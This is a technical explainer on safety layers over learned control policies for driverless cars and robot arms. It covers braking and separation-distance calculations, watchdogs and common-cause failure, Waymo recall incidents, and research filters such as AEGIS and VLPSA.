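B is hard to choose before the car has braked. Rain sensors and weather reports give hints. A gentle brake test at 1 m/s² shows that the brakes work, but it gives the same result whether the road allows 3.5 m/s² or 6 m/s². Unless the car has better information, B should be the lowest value the operational design domain permits.

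### What the actuators can deliver

Every motor has a maximum force, and the acceleration it produces depends on the load. If an arm can slow its empty gripper at 5 m/s², a payload that doubles the moving mass cuts the deceleration to 2.5 m/s². The stopping distance from 0.5 m/s then rises from 2.5 cm to 5 cm. The safety layer's calculations have to use either the actual payload mass or that of the heaviest payload the arm might carry.

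Actuators also have a limited speed. If a car's front wheels turn at 30° per second at most, turning them 6° for a swerve takes at least 0.2 s, and a car moving at 15 m/s travels 3 m in that time. A fallback that assumes instant steering could therefore hit an obstacle it was calculated to avoid.

Wear changes these numbers over months. Brake pads thin, hot brakes lose force, and gears develop play. A value of B measured on a new car is too optimistic for a car that is due for service, so the rule should use what the brakes can still deliver at the end of the maintenance interval.

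In an ordinary car the driver is the backup for many faults, because the driver's leg force on the pedal can still produce some braking. A driverless car needs built-in backups, such as two brake circuits with separate controllers and power supplies, or a steering motor with two independent sets of windings. These backups may not restore full performance. If one of two brake circuits fails and half the braking force remains, the car needs 37.5 m to stop from 15 m/s.

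The designer can make the rule always use the reduced value, which requires very long gaps, or use the full value and accept the small chance that a circuit fails during an emergency stop. The second option is reasonable only if the car detects the fault promptly and slows down. At 11 m/s, half the braking force is again enough to stop within 25.25 m, including latency. After slowing down, the car should leave the road at the next safe place.

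The safe response to a fault depends on the machine. Many robot arms have spring-loaded brakes that lock the joints when the power fails. A drone without power falls, so its fallback needs working motors.

### When the machine does not follow the command

The safety proof applies to the action the machine carries out, which may differ from the one the safety layer commands. If the layer commands an acceleration of −6 m/s² and the car reaches only −4 m/s², one step of the induction fails, and every later step depends on it.

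A small, bounded difference is easier to handle. For example, suppose the robot tool's permitted approach speed is twice its distance from an obstacle, and the motor can exceed each command by 0.02 m/s. The tool can then drift up to 1 cm past the boundary, where the barrier function commands a retreat at 0.02 m/s, which cancels the excess. Moving the boundary 1 cm farther from the obstacle restores the guarantee.

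For larger differences the machine needs the model monitor described with the braking rule. Noise delays detection, because a slightly noisy speed sensor can hide the 0.2 m/s discrepancy that weak brakes cause in the first cycle. After half a second the discrepancy is 1 m/s and clear, but the car has travelled 7 m. The monitor should use an accelerometer as well as the wheel sensors, because if the wheels lock on ice, the wheel sensors will indicate that the car has stopped while it is still sliding.

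If the brakes are already at full force, an alarm can't make them stop the vehicle sooner, but it can trigger a steering manoeuvre or a second brake circuit that isn't yet in use. Otherwise, the alarm is useful only for the rest of the drive, when the safety layer should assume the lower braking strength until someone has found the cause.

### Where the safety layer should run

If the safety layer and the task policy run on the same computer, a memory fault, an overheated chip or an object detector that uses too much processor time can stop both. The safety layer is usually small enough to run on its own simple processor with a separate power supply. Some safety processors run each instruction on two cores and compare the results, which catches many random hardware errors. Commands should reach the motors only through this processor, because any direct connection from the policy's computer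 would bypass the safety layer.

A watchdog is a timer that triggers the fallback unless it receives a regular signal. A simple one confirms only that a program is still running. A useful one also checks that:

- each sensor reading is recent, and its counter has increased since the last one
- messages are complete and their values physically possible
- each stage has finished within its time budget
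- voltages and temperatures are within limits.

The counter matters because a frozen camera can keep delivering the same image on time, so the list of objects appears normal while the car drives towards something new. This kind of watchdog cannot detect a wrong answer that arrives on time and in the correct format, such as an empty list when there is a van ahead. Detecting missed objects requires a second check.

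The rule should include the watchdog's timeout, because if the safety processor fails just after approving an action, the car continues with that action until the timer runs out. A timeout of 0.1 s fits within the interval T used above, but one of 0.5 s would add 6 m of travel. The brake controller should store the last approved stopping manoeuvre so that it can still stop the car after the timeout without further instructions.

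### Common-cause failure

Separate processors give little protection against a single event that defeats both channels, which engineers call a common-cause failure. In a simple model, each channel fails with probability q, and a fraction β of those failures affect both. The probability that both fail is then

βq + ((1 − β)q)².

With q = 0.001 and no shared causes, this is one in a million. If a tenth of failures have a shared cause, it is about one in 10,000, a hundred times as likely. Nearly all of that comes from the first term, so reducing the channels' independent failures hardly helps.

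If the task policy and the safety layer share a camera, mud on its lens can hide the van from both at once, even if they process the image with different neural networks. Tesla's visibility crashes may be an example of this kind of common-cause failure. NHTSA does not describe them that way, but glare that hid the road ahead would plausibly also have made it harder for a camera-based system to recognise that its view was impaired.

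Shared causes of failure can be harder to notice than a shared lens. Two cameras may look through the same dirty patch of windscreen, or two processors may use the same clock or the same faulty calibration file. A robot arm can block the view of two cameras mounted on the same side. Lidar and cameras both depend on light, so thick smoke can impair both, while radar still works.

Waymo describes its onboard validation layer as independent of the driving model. Separate software protects against the model's own mistakes, but protecting against a blocked sensor requires a separate sensor, preferably one that works on a different physical principle. If the budget allows only one addition, a forward-facing radar or lidar wired directly to the safety processor is a good candidate. It only needs to detect solid obstacles in the car's path and measure their distance, not identify them. A radar would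 need fine enough angular resolution to distinguish a stopped car from a roadside sign, or the car would brake for both.

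## Deployment in road vehicles

Companies that run driverless cars publish little about their safety layers. Public information about the designs at Waymo and NVIDIA comes from the companies themselves and leaves out much of what a safety proof would require.

### Waymo's validation layer

In a December 2025 post, Waymo described a driving system built around one large neural network. Part of the network merges camera, lidar and radar data over time into a list of objects and a set of learned features. A vision-language model, trained on text and pictures, interprets unusual scenes. A decoder uses the output of both to predict what other road users will do and to propose trajectories for the car. The cars carry smaller networks trained to copy the large one. Waymo trains the system with reinforcement learning in simulation. Software also flags poor driving in the fleet's records, generates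 a better alternative and adds it to the training data.

Waymo said in August 2026 that a separate validation layer then checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law, and acts as a "hard backstop" when one breaks a limit or risks a collision.

This closely matches the basic design of a safety layer over a learned policy. But Waymo calls the validation layer AI-based and says it uses techniques such as reinforcement learning, so a proof on paper, like the one for the braking rule, could not cover all of it. Neither post specifies which parts of the check are fixed formulas, what error bound they assume, or what the car does when the layer rejects a trajectory, which is the detail a safety proof would need most.

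It is also unclear how independent the check is, because the decoder that proposes trajectories also produces signals for validating them. If the validation layer relies on those signals and on the same list of objects, it will also miss any object the detector missed.

The vision-language model helps the car respond to hazards that distance measurements alone would miss. Waymo's example is a burning vehicle on a road where the lanes are still clear. A distance rule would let the car drive past, but the model can prompt the car to turn round or take another route. Waymo considers such models too slow to control the car directly, so they only provide input to the faster system.

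### NVIDIA's two stacks

NVIDIA, which supplies computers and software to carmakers, pairs a safety-certified perception and planning system with an end-to-end learned one. The learned system runs Alpamayo, a vision-language-action model (a large policy that maps camera images and written instructions to actions).

NVIDIA's pairing of a learned driving system with a conventional one resembles the Simplex architecture, in which safety depends on the module that switches between the two controllers. NVIDIA's product description does not cover that module, or whether the conventional system checks every action or takes over only in emergencies. A conventional system with its own detector could catch objects that the learned system misses, an advantage over having both rely on one list of detected objects. The version launched in the Mercedes-Benz CLA still relies on a human driver to supervise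 it.

### A research van with a policy trained in simulation

Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026) describe a full-size Ford E-Transit van in much more detail in *Sim2Real-AD*. They trained its task policy with reinforcement learning in CARLA, a driving simulator. Vision-language models supplied part of the reward by comparing scenes with written descriptions, such as one of a pedestrian crossing ahead. The van carries only the small policy network. A vision-language model running on the van's computer took 580 ms per decision, long enough for a car at 15 m/s to travel 8.7 m.

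In the simulator, the policy received a perfect overhead map with separate layers for the road, vehicles, pedestrians and so on. The van has to make this map from its front camera's images. A pretrained network labels each pixel, and software projects the labels onto the ground, which it assumes is flat.

The policy's outputs also had to change, because the same steering command turns a van and a car by different amounts. The policy now outputs a desired speed and the curvature of the path, κ. The front wheels must then turn by

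δ = arctan(Lκ),

where L is the distance between the axles. For a bend with a radius of 10 m, this gives 16.0° for the simulated car and 20.2° for the longer van. Calibrating the van took about half an hour.

Changing the inputs and outputs together made training unstable, so Huang and colleagues changed the outputs first. They trained the policy for about a million steps with the perfect map, then for another half a million with maps made from simulated camera images.

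After conversion, the policy completed 27% of its routes in simulated traffic, down from 57%. Of the converted policy's 30 test runs, nine ended in a collision and 13 ended when it ran a red light. In four simulated towns that the policy had not trained in, neither version completed more than 10% of its routes.

On December 23, 2025, the team tested the van on quiet roads in Madison, Wisconsin, with a safety driver aboard. They compared the policy with another whose reward came from a simpler vision-language comparison:

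| Task | Successes in 20 trials, main policy | Successes in 20 trials, simpler reward |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a car | 18 | 14 |
| Pass a stationary obstacle | 16 | 5 |
| Stop at a stop sign, sometimes with a pedestrian near | 15 | 2 |

The van succeeded more often than the simulated car because its tasks were short, slow and isolated. The trials used one van on one day, and Huang and colleagues fairly call them a proof of concept.

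### What the van's safety layer checked

The safety layer capped the speed at 15 km/h, limited how fast the steering could change, and allowed the van to stray at most 0.8 m from the centre of its lane. It braked hard if the camera stopped delivering images, the vehicle's data connection failed, the policy produced an invalid number, or the van left a permitted area. The safety driver could also take over at any time.

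Most of these checks concern the van's own condition, not the road ahead. The published pseudocode also includes a check that brakes for any obstacle within a set radius, but the written description of the safety layer omits it, so it is unclear whether the van used it. At the stop sign, the safety driver had to intervene to prevent a collision or traffic violation in four trials with the main policy and 16 with the other, even though both ran with the same safety layer.

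The camera map would have been a poor basis for an obstacle check. In 200 simulated frames, the vehicles and pedestrians on that map had an overlap (IoU) of less than 0.01 with their true positions. The van also carried three lidars and a radar, which the policy did not use, so a lidar check like the one by Bansal and colleagues would have needed no new sensors.

The speed cap probably improved safety the most. A vehicle that brakes at 6 m/s² after a latency of 0.3 s needs 2.7 m to stop from 15 km/h, but 10.8 m from 35 km/h, the highest speed the policy could request.

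Huang and colleagues also prove a "transfer guarantee", which limits how much reward the policy can lose on the real vehicle. It covers only expected reward, and it is very loose. One of its terms is

2R_max·δ/(1 − γ)²,

where R_max is the largest reward per step and δ, here, measures how much the real and simulated observations differ, on a scale from 0 to 1. With the γ of 0.98 used in training, this comes to 5,000·R_max·δ. Since no two policies can differ by more than 100·R_max in total reward, the guarantee is empty unless δ is below 0.02.

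### Stopping, pulling over or driving on

The van's fallback was full braking with the wheels straight. That suits a 15 km/h test on a quiet road, but a car in ordinary traffic needs more than one fallback:

| Fallback | Where it suits | What must still work | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake to a stop in the lane | Slow city streets | The brakes | A crash from behind, or a blocked road |
| Pull over | Roads with a free kerb or a shoulder | Steering, and detection beside and behind the car | Hitting someone beside the car, or stopping in a closed area |
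| Continue slowly to a safer place | Freeways, bridges and tunnels | Almost everything | The fault gets worse on the way |

A stationary car is not safe on a freeway, although the braking rule treats it as safe. A driver approaching at 30 m/s who takes 1.5 s to react and brakes at 6 m/s² needs 120 m to stop, and may not see the stationary car that early. The safety layer therefore has to keep a route to the shoulder or an exit available before anything fails. CBT News' *Waymo launches first U.S. driverless freeway rides in major cities* reports that Waymo's cars can leave the freeway for a nearby road if necessary.

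Stopping in the lane also causes problems in a city, because the car can block other vehicles, including ambulances. A driverless Waymo stalled during a U-turn and held up the US vice president's motorcade until a police officer drove it away, according to The San Francisco Standard's *A stalled Waymo brought Kamala Harris’ motorcade to a halt in SF* (2024).

A car can follow its instructions for pulling over and still block traffic. The San Francisco Standard's *Waymo, newly unleashed on freeways, causes chaos on 101 ramp* (2024) describes a Waymo that came to a closed road on its way back to the depot. The only other route was the freeway, which Waymo's cars used only with a human driver at the time. The car pulled out of the traffic lane into an area blocked by cones. Other vehicles followed it, including five more Waymos, and staff needed up to half an hour to clear the lanes. The first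 car had stayed within its operational design domain and found a place to stop, but nobody had checked what the cars behind it would do.

### Tempe, 2018

Two earlier crashes show how a detector and a fallback can fail in traffic. Neither is known to have involved a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates major transport accidents in the US, found that the car had detected her 5.6 s before the impact. The software then classified her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier movements to predict her path, so it failed to predict that she would walk into the car's lane.

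The software detected the danger 1.2 s before the impact but delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay so that the car would not brake hard for false alarms. The car covered about 18 m in that second and hit her at 39 mph. Uber relied on the safety driver to intervene in such cases, but the driver had been looking at a phone.

The detector had reported an object in time, so this was not a miss in the sense used here. A tracker should keep an object's measured velocity when the object's class changes. A safety rule would also have needed to count the one-second delay as latency.

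### San Francisco, 2023

In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, ran her over and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 6 m, reaching more than 7 mph. The San Francisco Standard reported that Cruise lost its permit to operate in the city after a series of incidents, including this one.

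Cruise commissioned a report from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. According to that analysis, the software mistook the collision for a side impact, after which the car was meant to move out of traffic. A side camera showed the woman's legs throughout, but the software did not track them.

A rule based on the gap ahead would not have prevented this, because it does not account for someone under the car. The fallback also began from a state its designers had not planned for. After a collision, a car should stay where it is until a person has confirmed that nobody is underneath or beside it. On a fast road the car may need to move sooner, but a person should make that decision too.

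### Recognising a hazard and acting on it

Waymo's recalls since late 2025 include cars that did not recognise a hazard and cars that recognised one and still drove on. The difference matters because a better detector can fix only the first problem. The filings are Waymo's own accounts, submitted to NHTSA:

| Event | What the car recognised | What failed |
|---|---|---|
| School bus, September 2025 | The bus | The car slowed to 5 mph, then drove on too early |
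| Closed ramps in Phoenix, April 2026 | Not the closure signs | Recognition |
| Flooded road in Texas, April 2026 | Possibly impassable water | The car slowed but did not stop |
| Police officer directing traffic, May 2026 | The signal to stop | The car moved off after losing sight of the officer |
| Closed freeway lanes near San Francisco, May 2026 | Not stated for each car | Recognition, priorities or both |

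The clearest failure to act involved a flooded road. On April 20, an empty Waymo on a 40 mph road detected water that it might not be able to cross and continued at reduced speed, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026) places the event in San Antonio during extreme weather. Slowing down does little good if the water is too deep to cross at any speed. A stricter rule would treat water of unknown depth as an obstacle, but it would cause some needless stops at puddles.

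Waymo's interim remedy narrowed the operational design domain through weather controls and map changes, without changing the driving software. This works only if Waymo can predict where floods will occur. In May it paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

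In both the school-bus case, described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, and the case involving the police officer, the car responded correctly at first and then stopped obeying too soon. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, an officer at the junction signalled the car to stop, and it did. Cross traffic then hid the officer, the junction looked clear, and the car moved forward into a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction. TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi* also describes a car that first stopped fully at the line.

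The temporal-logic rule given earlier would have kept the car out of the junction *until* the officer signalled go. The car behaved as if the order lasted only while it could see the officer. A detector test on single images would not find this fault, because the car had read the signal correctly. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo finished updating its cars on November 6.

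### Closed freeway lanes

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), on freeway construction zones, includes both kinds of failure. On two days in April, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo attributed the May events to the cars failing to recognise the construction zone "and/or" wrongly giving priority to avoiding other freeway hazards.

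A safety layer could produce that second cause by itself. For example, a safety rule may require a car to keep its distance from a slow lorry, while entering a closed lane only lowers the reward in the policy's training. A layer that looks for the nearest allowed action may then steer the car between two cones into the closed lane. To prevent this, the lane closure must also be a safety rule, ranked against the distance rule. Waymo has not published enough to establish whether its cars made this mistake.

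Waymo's June software remedy improved recognition, changed the priorities and made the car slow down whenever it might be in a construction zone. Every driverless car had the new software by June 29. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo still recorded eight closed-lane events between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9.

On November 11, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways because of two incidents earlier that month, calling the cars an "imminent hazard". The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* reports that three of the cars entered a construction zone on November 5, and that another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic the next day. After the ban, Waymo stopped driverless freeway trips nationwide and issued another recall.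 It was still working on a remedy at the end of the month.

Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that in a traffic break, a patrol car with flashing lights weaves slowly across all the lanes so that nobody can pass. The patrol car blocks only part of the road at any moment, so a rule about gaps would allow a car to pass through the open part. A Waymo briefly used the shoulder to try to pass. It is not publicly known whether the Waymo failed to recognise the patrol car's purpose or recognised it and went on.

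None of the closed-lane events in the autumn caused a collision or an injury, so the problem would not have shown up in crash statistics. Waymo's own figures show it comparing well with human drivers on those statistics.

### A child behind a parked car

On January 23, 2026, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), she ran out between two stopped vehicles while the car was travelling at 17 mph. The limit there was 25 mph, but a 15 mph zone had ended about 40 feet earlier.

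Waymo says in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that its car detected a pedestrian as soon as she began to emerge and braked to under 6 mph before hitting her. Waymo estimates from its model that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. If these figures are right, the detector and the brakes both worked well.

The car's speed before she appeared is harder to defend. Braking with a given force over a given distance reduces the square of the speed by a fixed amount. Here the car slowed from about 17 mph to 6 mph, a reduction of about 17² − 6² = 253, so the same braking would have stopped a car travelling at 15 mph (15² = 225). This calculation uses Waymo's rounded figures and assumes that the girl would have appeared when the car was the same distance away, but it suggests that driving 2 mph slower might have prevented the collision.

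NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) opens an investigation into whether the car showed appropriate caution with children, a crossing guard and double-parked vehicles nearby. Comparing the car with a human driver in the same situation tests its reaction, but not its choice of speed. A safety rule can cover that choice by limiting speed where the view is blocked and children are likely to be present.

After the impact, the Waymo stopped in its lane. A remote worker called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. The NTSB's account is preliminary, and NHTSA is also examining the response after the impact.

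### What to check on the road

Proving the safety rule and testing the detector would not reveal most of these failures. Before removing the safety driver, a deployer should recreate whole situations on a closed course and record separately whether the car recognised the hazard, which rule applied, what the policy proposed and what the car did. A car should fail the test if it stops at a flooded lane only because a parked vehicle is in the way.

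The staged scenes should also change partway through. A lorry can hide the officer for ten seconds, or a school bus can disappear behind another vehicle with its stop arm still out. Cones should be far enough apart for the test car to fit between them, and a slow vehicle in the open lane should create an incentive to leave that lane.

Deployers need to test fallbacks on the actual routes. For every stretch of road, they should know where a car can stop, how long it takes to get there, and whether stopping there would block an ambulance or lead other cars into a closed area. The tests should include a dummy under the car and a failed connection to the remote workers.

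While a safety driver is still in charge, the deployer can also run the safety layer without letting it act, and record every action it would have changed. This quickly reveals needless interventions. To find interventions it would have missed, someone has to review the times when the driver braked and the safety layer would not have.

A fix needs to be tested on new scenes as well as the ones that prompted it. According to The Straits Times, most of Waymo's school-bus violations occurred after the company said it had deployed a fix. The closed-lane events also recurred within months.

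The deployer needs a rule for stopping the fleet, because cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake. One Waymo entered a closed construction zone in Phoenix on April 11. Five more did on April 19, and the company's safety committee began its review the next day. If the first event had automatically closed the ramps there to the fleet, the other five cars would probably have stayed out.

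## Deployment on robot arms, drones and other machines

A robot arm is in some ways easier to make safe than a driverless car, because it usually moves slowly and can stop within a few centimetres. But unlike a car, which should avoid all contact with objects, an arm has to touch the cup it picks up and the shelf it puts the cup on, so its safety layer needs an exception for those objects. The safety layer also has to account for the whole arm, since the elbow can hit a lamp while the gripper is nowhere near it, and for whatever the gripper is holding, since a broom can add a metre of length that the designers didn't model.

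A robot arm can normally stop safely because its joints can hold their position. However, if it freezes while pressing someone's hand against a table or pouring boiling water, the pressing or pouring continues. A humanoid robot may fall over if it freezes mid-step, and some drones have to keep moving forward to stay in the air.

Several research groups have tested safety layers for robot arms on the same task policy, π0.5, a vision-language-action model from Physical Intelligence. π0.5 learned by imitating demonstrations, not by reinforcement learning.

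### AEGIS

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, built a safety layer called AEGIS around π0.5. It works in five steps:

1. A vision-language model receives the written instruction and a camera image, and names the one object that the arm is most likely to hit, such as "red milk carton".
2. A text-prompted detector searches the image for that name, and AEGIS keeps the box with the highest confidence.
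3. Depth data from two viewpoints turn the contents of the box into a cloud of points in space. Software deletes any points outside the workspace, then the 20% farthest from the cloud's centre, and keeps the largest cluster that remains.
4. Software fits the smallest ellipsoid (a stretched or flattened sphere) that encloses those points. A second ellipsoid encloses the gripper.
5. A barrier function measures the gap between the two ellipsoids, and a quadratic program finds the allowed action closest to the proposed one.

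The decay rate is 10 per second, so at a gap of 5 cm the gripper may approach at up to 0.5 m/s. AEGIS checks an action every 0.05 s, and between checks the gripper can cover at most half the remaining gap. Correcting an action takes less than half a millisecond.

Hu and colleagues tested AEGIS on SafeLIBERO, a benchmark they made by adding obstacles to 16 simulated household tasks from an existing benchmark, LIBERO. Each task has two scenarios, one with obstacles close to the target object and one with obstacles directly in the arm's path. They ran each of the 32 scenarios in 50 random arrangements, for 1,600 runs in total. A collision does not end a run, so the robot can hit something and still complete its task.

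| Motion allowed | Collision-free runs, policy alone | Collision-free runs, AEGIS | Tasks completed, policy alone | Tasks completed, AEGIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation only | 18.7% | 77.9% | 50.9% | 68.1% |
| Translation and rotation | 17.1% | 68.9% | 57.8% | 67.5% |

The guarded robot completed more tasks, partly because an arm that knocks over a carton may hide the object it is supposed to pick up. The exception was the suite of long tasks with full motion, where the completion rate fell from 54.3% to 46.3%. Hu and colleagues saw the arm avoid an obstacle, end up higher above the table than in its training data, and fail to return.

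Their safety theorem guarantees that the gripper will never hit the obstacle, provided that AEGIS has identified the right obstacle and each ellipsoid encloses its whole object. Almost a third of the runs with full motion still included a collision. Hu and colleagues blame most of these collisions on perception errors, in which AEGIS chose the wrong obstacle, misjudged its location, or made an ellipsoid too small. Others involved parts of the arm above the gripper, which AEGIS does not protect.

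Step 3 can break the theorem's assumption even when the detector works perfectly. It deletes the 20% of points farthest from the obstacle's centre, which removes stray measurements. If the obstacle is a saucepan, however, those points may well be on the handle, and deleting them can leave the handle outside the ellipsoid.

Hu and colleagues also ran two tasks on a real arm, where AEGIS avoided obstacles that the unguarded policy hit. They give no success rates for these tests.

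### Protecting the whole arm and the object it holds

The safety layer in *VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026), also called VLPSA, treats everything solid as an obstacle, so it doesn't have to identify what each obstacle is. It builds an occupancy map and computes a barrier function from the map by solving Poisson's equation, as Bahati and colleagues did for walking robots.

To protect the whole arm, VLPSA places several hundred points over the arm's surface and applies the barrier condition to each one. It also enlarges every obstacle by the spacing of the points to protect the parts of the arm between them. When the gripper closes on an object, VLPSA adds points on the surface of a volume that encloses the object. The proof then covers both the arm and the object, provided the object stays fixed in the gripper and inside that volume.

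A detailed map takes a long time to process. With 1 cm cells throughout a cube 2.4 m wide, one update took 262 ms. Wilkinson and colleagues instead use 3 cm cells for the whole cube and 1 cm cells only around the task, which reduced the update time to 8.5 ms. A coarse cell counts as filled if any part of it is filled, so an obstacle can look larger on the coarse grid but cannot disappear from it.

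They compared VLPSA with AEGIS on SafeLIBERO, with full motion:

| Safety layer | Collision-free runs | Tasks completed | Tasks completed without a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.1% | 49.1% | 18.3% |
| AEGIS, re-run | 73.0% | 68.1% | 54.4% |
| VLPSA without points on the held object | 76.7% | 52.2% | 38.0% |
| VLPSA | 91.2% | 55.5% | 52.1% |

Collisions occurred in 27.0% of runs with AEGIS and 8.8% with VLPSA. The shares of tasks completed safely, 52.1% and 54.4%, differed by less than the margin of error. Some of VLPSA's failures happened because the policy kept reaching for an object that the filter blocked it from touching. In others, the arm was holding something and needed a long detour, which the policy does not plan. VLPSA leaves more tasks unfinished than AEGIS, but it is the better choice where a collision would do serious harm, such as near people or glassware.

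Wilkinson and colleagues gave AEGIS the obstacle's true name instead of relying on its vision-language model, which gave it one advantage in the comparison. They also changed the control rate and how they counted collisions, so these figures are not comparable with those Hu and colleagues published. Even with the right name, AEGIS had a collision in 27% of runs, so better naming alone would not prevent all of its collisions.

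VLPSA's remaining collisions had three causes. Some obstacles were never in view of a sensor, some held objects slipped in the gripper, and the simulator sometimes registered contact between objects that were visibly apart, which could push the arm off course. The first two would also happen on a real robot.

### VLPSA on a real arm

Wilkinson and colleagues then trained π0.5 further on 430 demonstrations in which a person steered a real arm to put a banana in a bowl. None included obstacles. The policy plans 16 actions at a time and replans 10 times a second. The software uses data from two lidars and two stereo cameras to update a map 40 times a second, and the filter corrects the arm's motion 150 times a second.

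The filter therefore reacts much faster than the policy, but only to what is already on the map. A hand moving at 1.6 m/s travels 4 cm between map updates and at least 8 cm between lidar scans, since the lidars run at 20 Hz or less.

On a cluttered table, the policy without the filter delivered the banana but hit several objects on the way. With the filter, it delivered the banana without hitting anything. In a longer trial, the policy with the filter completed the task twice while a person and a ball kept entering the workspace. These demonstrations are too few to give a collision rate.

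The arm has to touch the banana and the bowl, so the software finds both with a YOLO detector and erases the contents of their bounding boxes from the map. The software therefore depends on a learned detector again, which the map was supposed to prevent. If somebody's fingers are inside the banana's box, the software could erase them too, and the proof would then be based on that space being empty. Using a tighter outline than a box would reduce the risk, as would erasing nothing while a person is within reach.

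### Moving obstacles and longer plans

The vision-language model in AEGIS is too slow to run at every step. *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a faster way to tell targets from obstacles. Inside π0.5, one attention head, a small component of the model, reliably gives the most weight to the part of the image that contains the object the arm is about to approach. The paper's filter reads these weights at every step, exempts the object with the most weight, and treats all other tracked objects as obstacles. If two objects have almost equal weight, it exempts neither.

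Park and colleagues added moving obstacles to SafeLIBERO and compared their filter with one that received the obstacle's true position at the start of each run but never updated it. Averaged over the four groups of tasks, 71% of runs with the fixed position had a collision, compared with 27% with their filter. With stationary obstacles, their filter did slightly worse, at 27% against 21%. It protects only the gripper, and it uses 49 of the 50 ms available per step on a powerful workstation, so a slower computer would not finish in time. They describe their barrier function as a practical margin, not a formal guarantee.

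*Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (English, Zheng and Ewetz, 2026) corrects the plan while the policy is still producing it. The policy, π0.5, starts from random numbers and refines them in ten rounds into a sequence of ten actions. After each round, the software predicts the gripper's path, changes the plan as little as needed to keep the gripper clear of obstacles, and passes the changed plan to the next round. The policy can then adapt the rest of the plan to the correction.

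In this test, 82.8% of runs were collision-free and the robot completed 81.6% of tasks, compared with 77.9% and 68.1% in AEGIS's published results. On long tasks, completions rose from 43.8% to 76.8%. But English and colleagues took the obstacles' positions from the simulator, while AEGIS had to detect them itself. That difference could account for the entire five-point lead in collision-free runs. The gain on long tasks is harder to explain this way, and it suggests that early, small corrections disturb the policy less than late ones.

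### How far an arm must stay from people

The usual rule for an arm that shares a workspace with people is speed and separation monitoring. The arm slows down as a person approaches, and must be able to stop before they meet. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) sets out the terms of the separation distance, which come from the technical specification ISO/TS 15066:

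S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r·T_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r.

Here v_h is the person's speed towards the arm and v_r the arm's speed towards the person. T_r is the system's reaction time, T_s the time the arm takes to stop, and S_s the distance it covers while stopping. C allows for how far a hand can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects it. Z_d and Z_r allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the arm, so Z_d serves the same purpose as the error bound ε.

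ISO, the international standards body, issued that specification in 2016. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, explain that it covered people and robots working together, which the 2011 robot standard did not address. The current standard for robot cells, ISO 10218-2 (*Robotics*, 2025), includes most of the specification's requirements. Its Annex L covers the separation distance and is mandatory for anyone claiming to meet the standard, so a team should base its calculation on that annex.

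Suppose a person walks at 1.6 m/s towards an arm that is moving towards them at 1 m/s. The arm needs 0.3 s and 0.15 m to stop, and the allowances C, Z_d and Z_r add up to 0.3 m. The reaction time makes a large difference:

| Part of the distance | Reaction time 0.1 s (m) | Reaction time 0.3 s (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Person's movement until the arm has stopped | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| Arm's movement before it brakes | 0.10 | 0.30 |
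| Arm's stopping distance | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Allowances | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Total | 1.19 | 1.71 |

A learned detector that adds 0.2 s to the reaction time therefore requires another 52 cm of floor on every side from which people can approach. A less accurate detector would require even more, because it would increase Z_d.

The assumed speed of the person matters just as much. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* gives 1.6 m/s for walking and 2 m/s for a reaching arm, although designers may use the lower figure if the resulting distance exceeds half a metre. *Distributed Virtual Model Control* assumed only 0.8 m/s because its workspace was small. Its reaction and stopping times total 0.23 s, during which a person moving at that speed covers 18 cm. At 2 m/s, a hand would cover 46 cm, so a quick grab could reach the robot before it stops.

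### Slowing down instead of stopping

Designers can also solve the formula for the highest safe speed at the current distance. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, use a person's speed of 1.6 m/s, a reaction time of 0.15 s, a deceleration of 2.5 m/s² and a margin of 0.25 m. With these values, the arm may approach at up to 0.56 m/s when the person is 1 m away and must stop at 0.49 m. If the reaction time were 0.2 s longer, the arm would have to slow to 0.19 m/s at 1 m and stop at 0.81 m.

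This rule wastes a lot of time because it assumes the person is always walking straight at the arm. Parma and colleagues instead measure the person's speed and acceleration, and predict the smallest gap between the person and the arm if the arm made an emergency stop now. A barrier function keeps that gap above the margin. If no action satisfies this constraint, the arm brakes as hard as it can.

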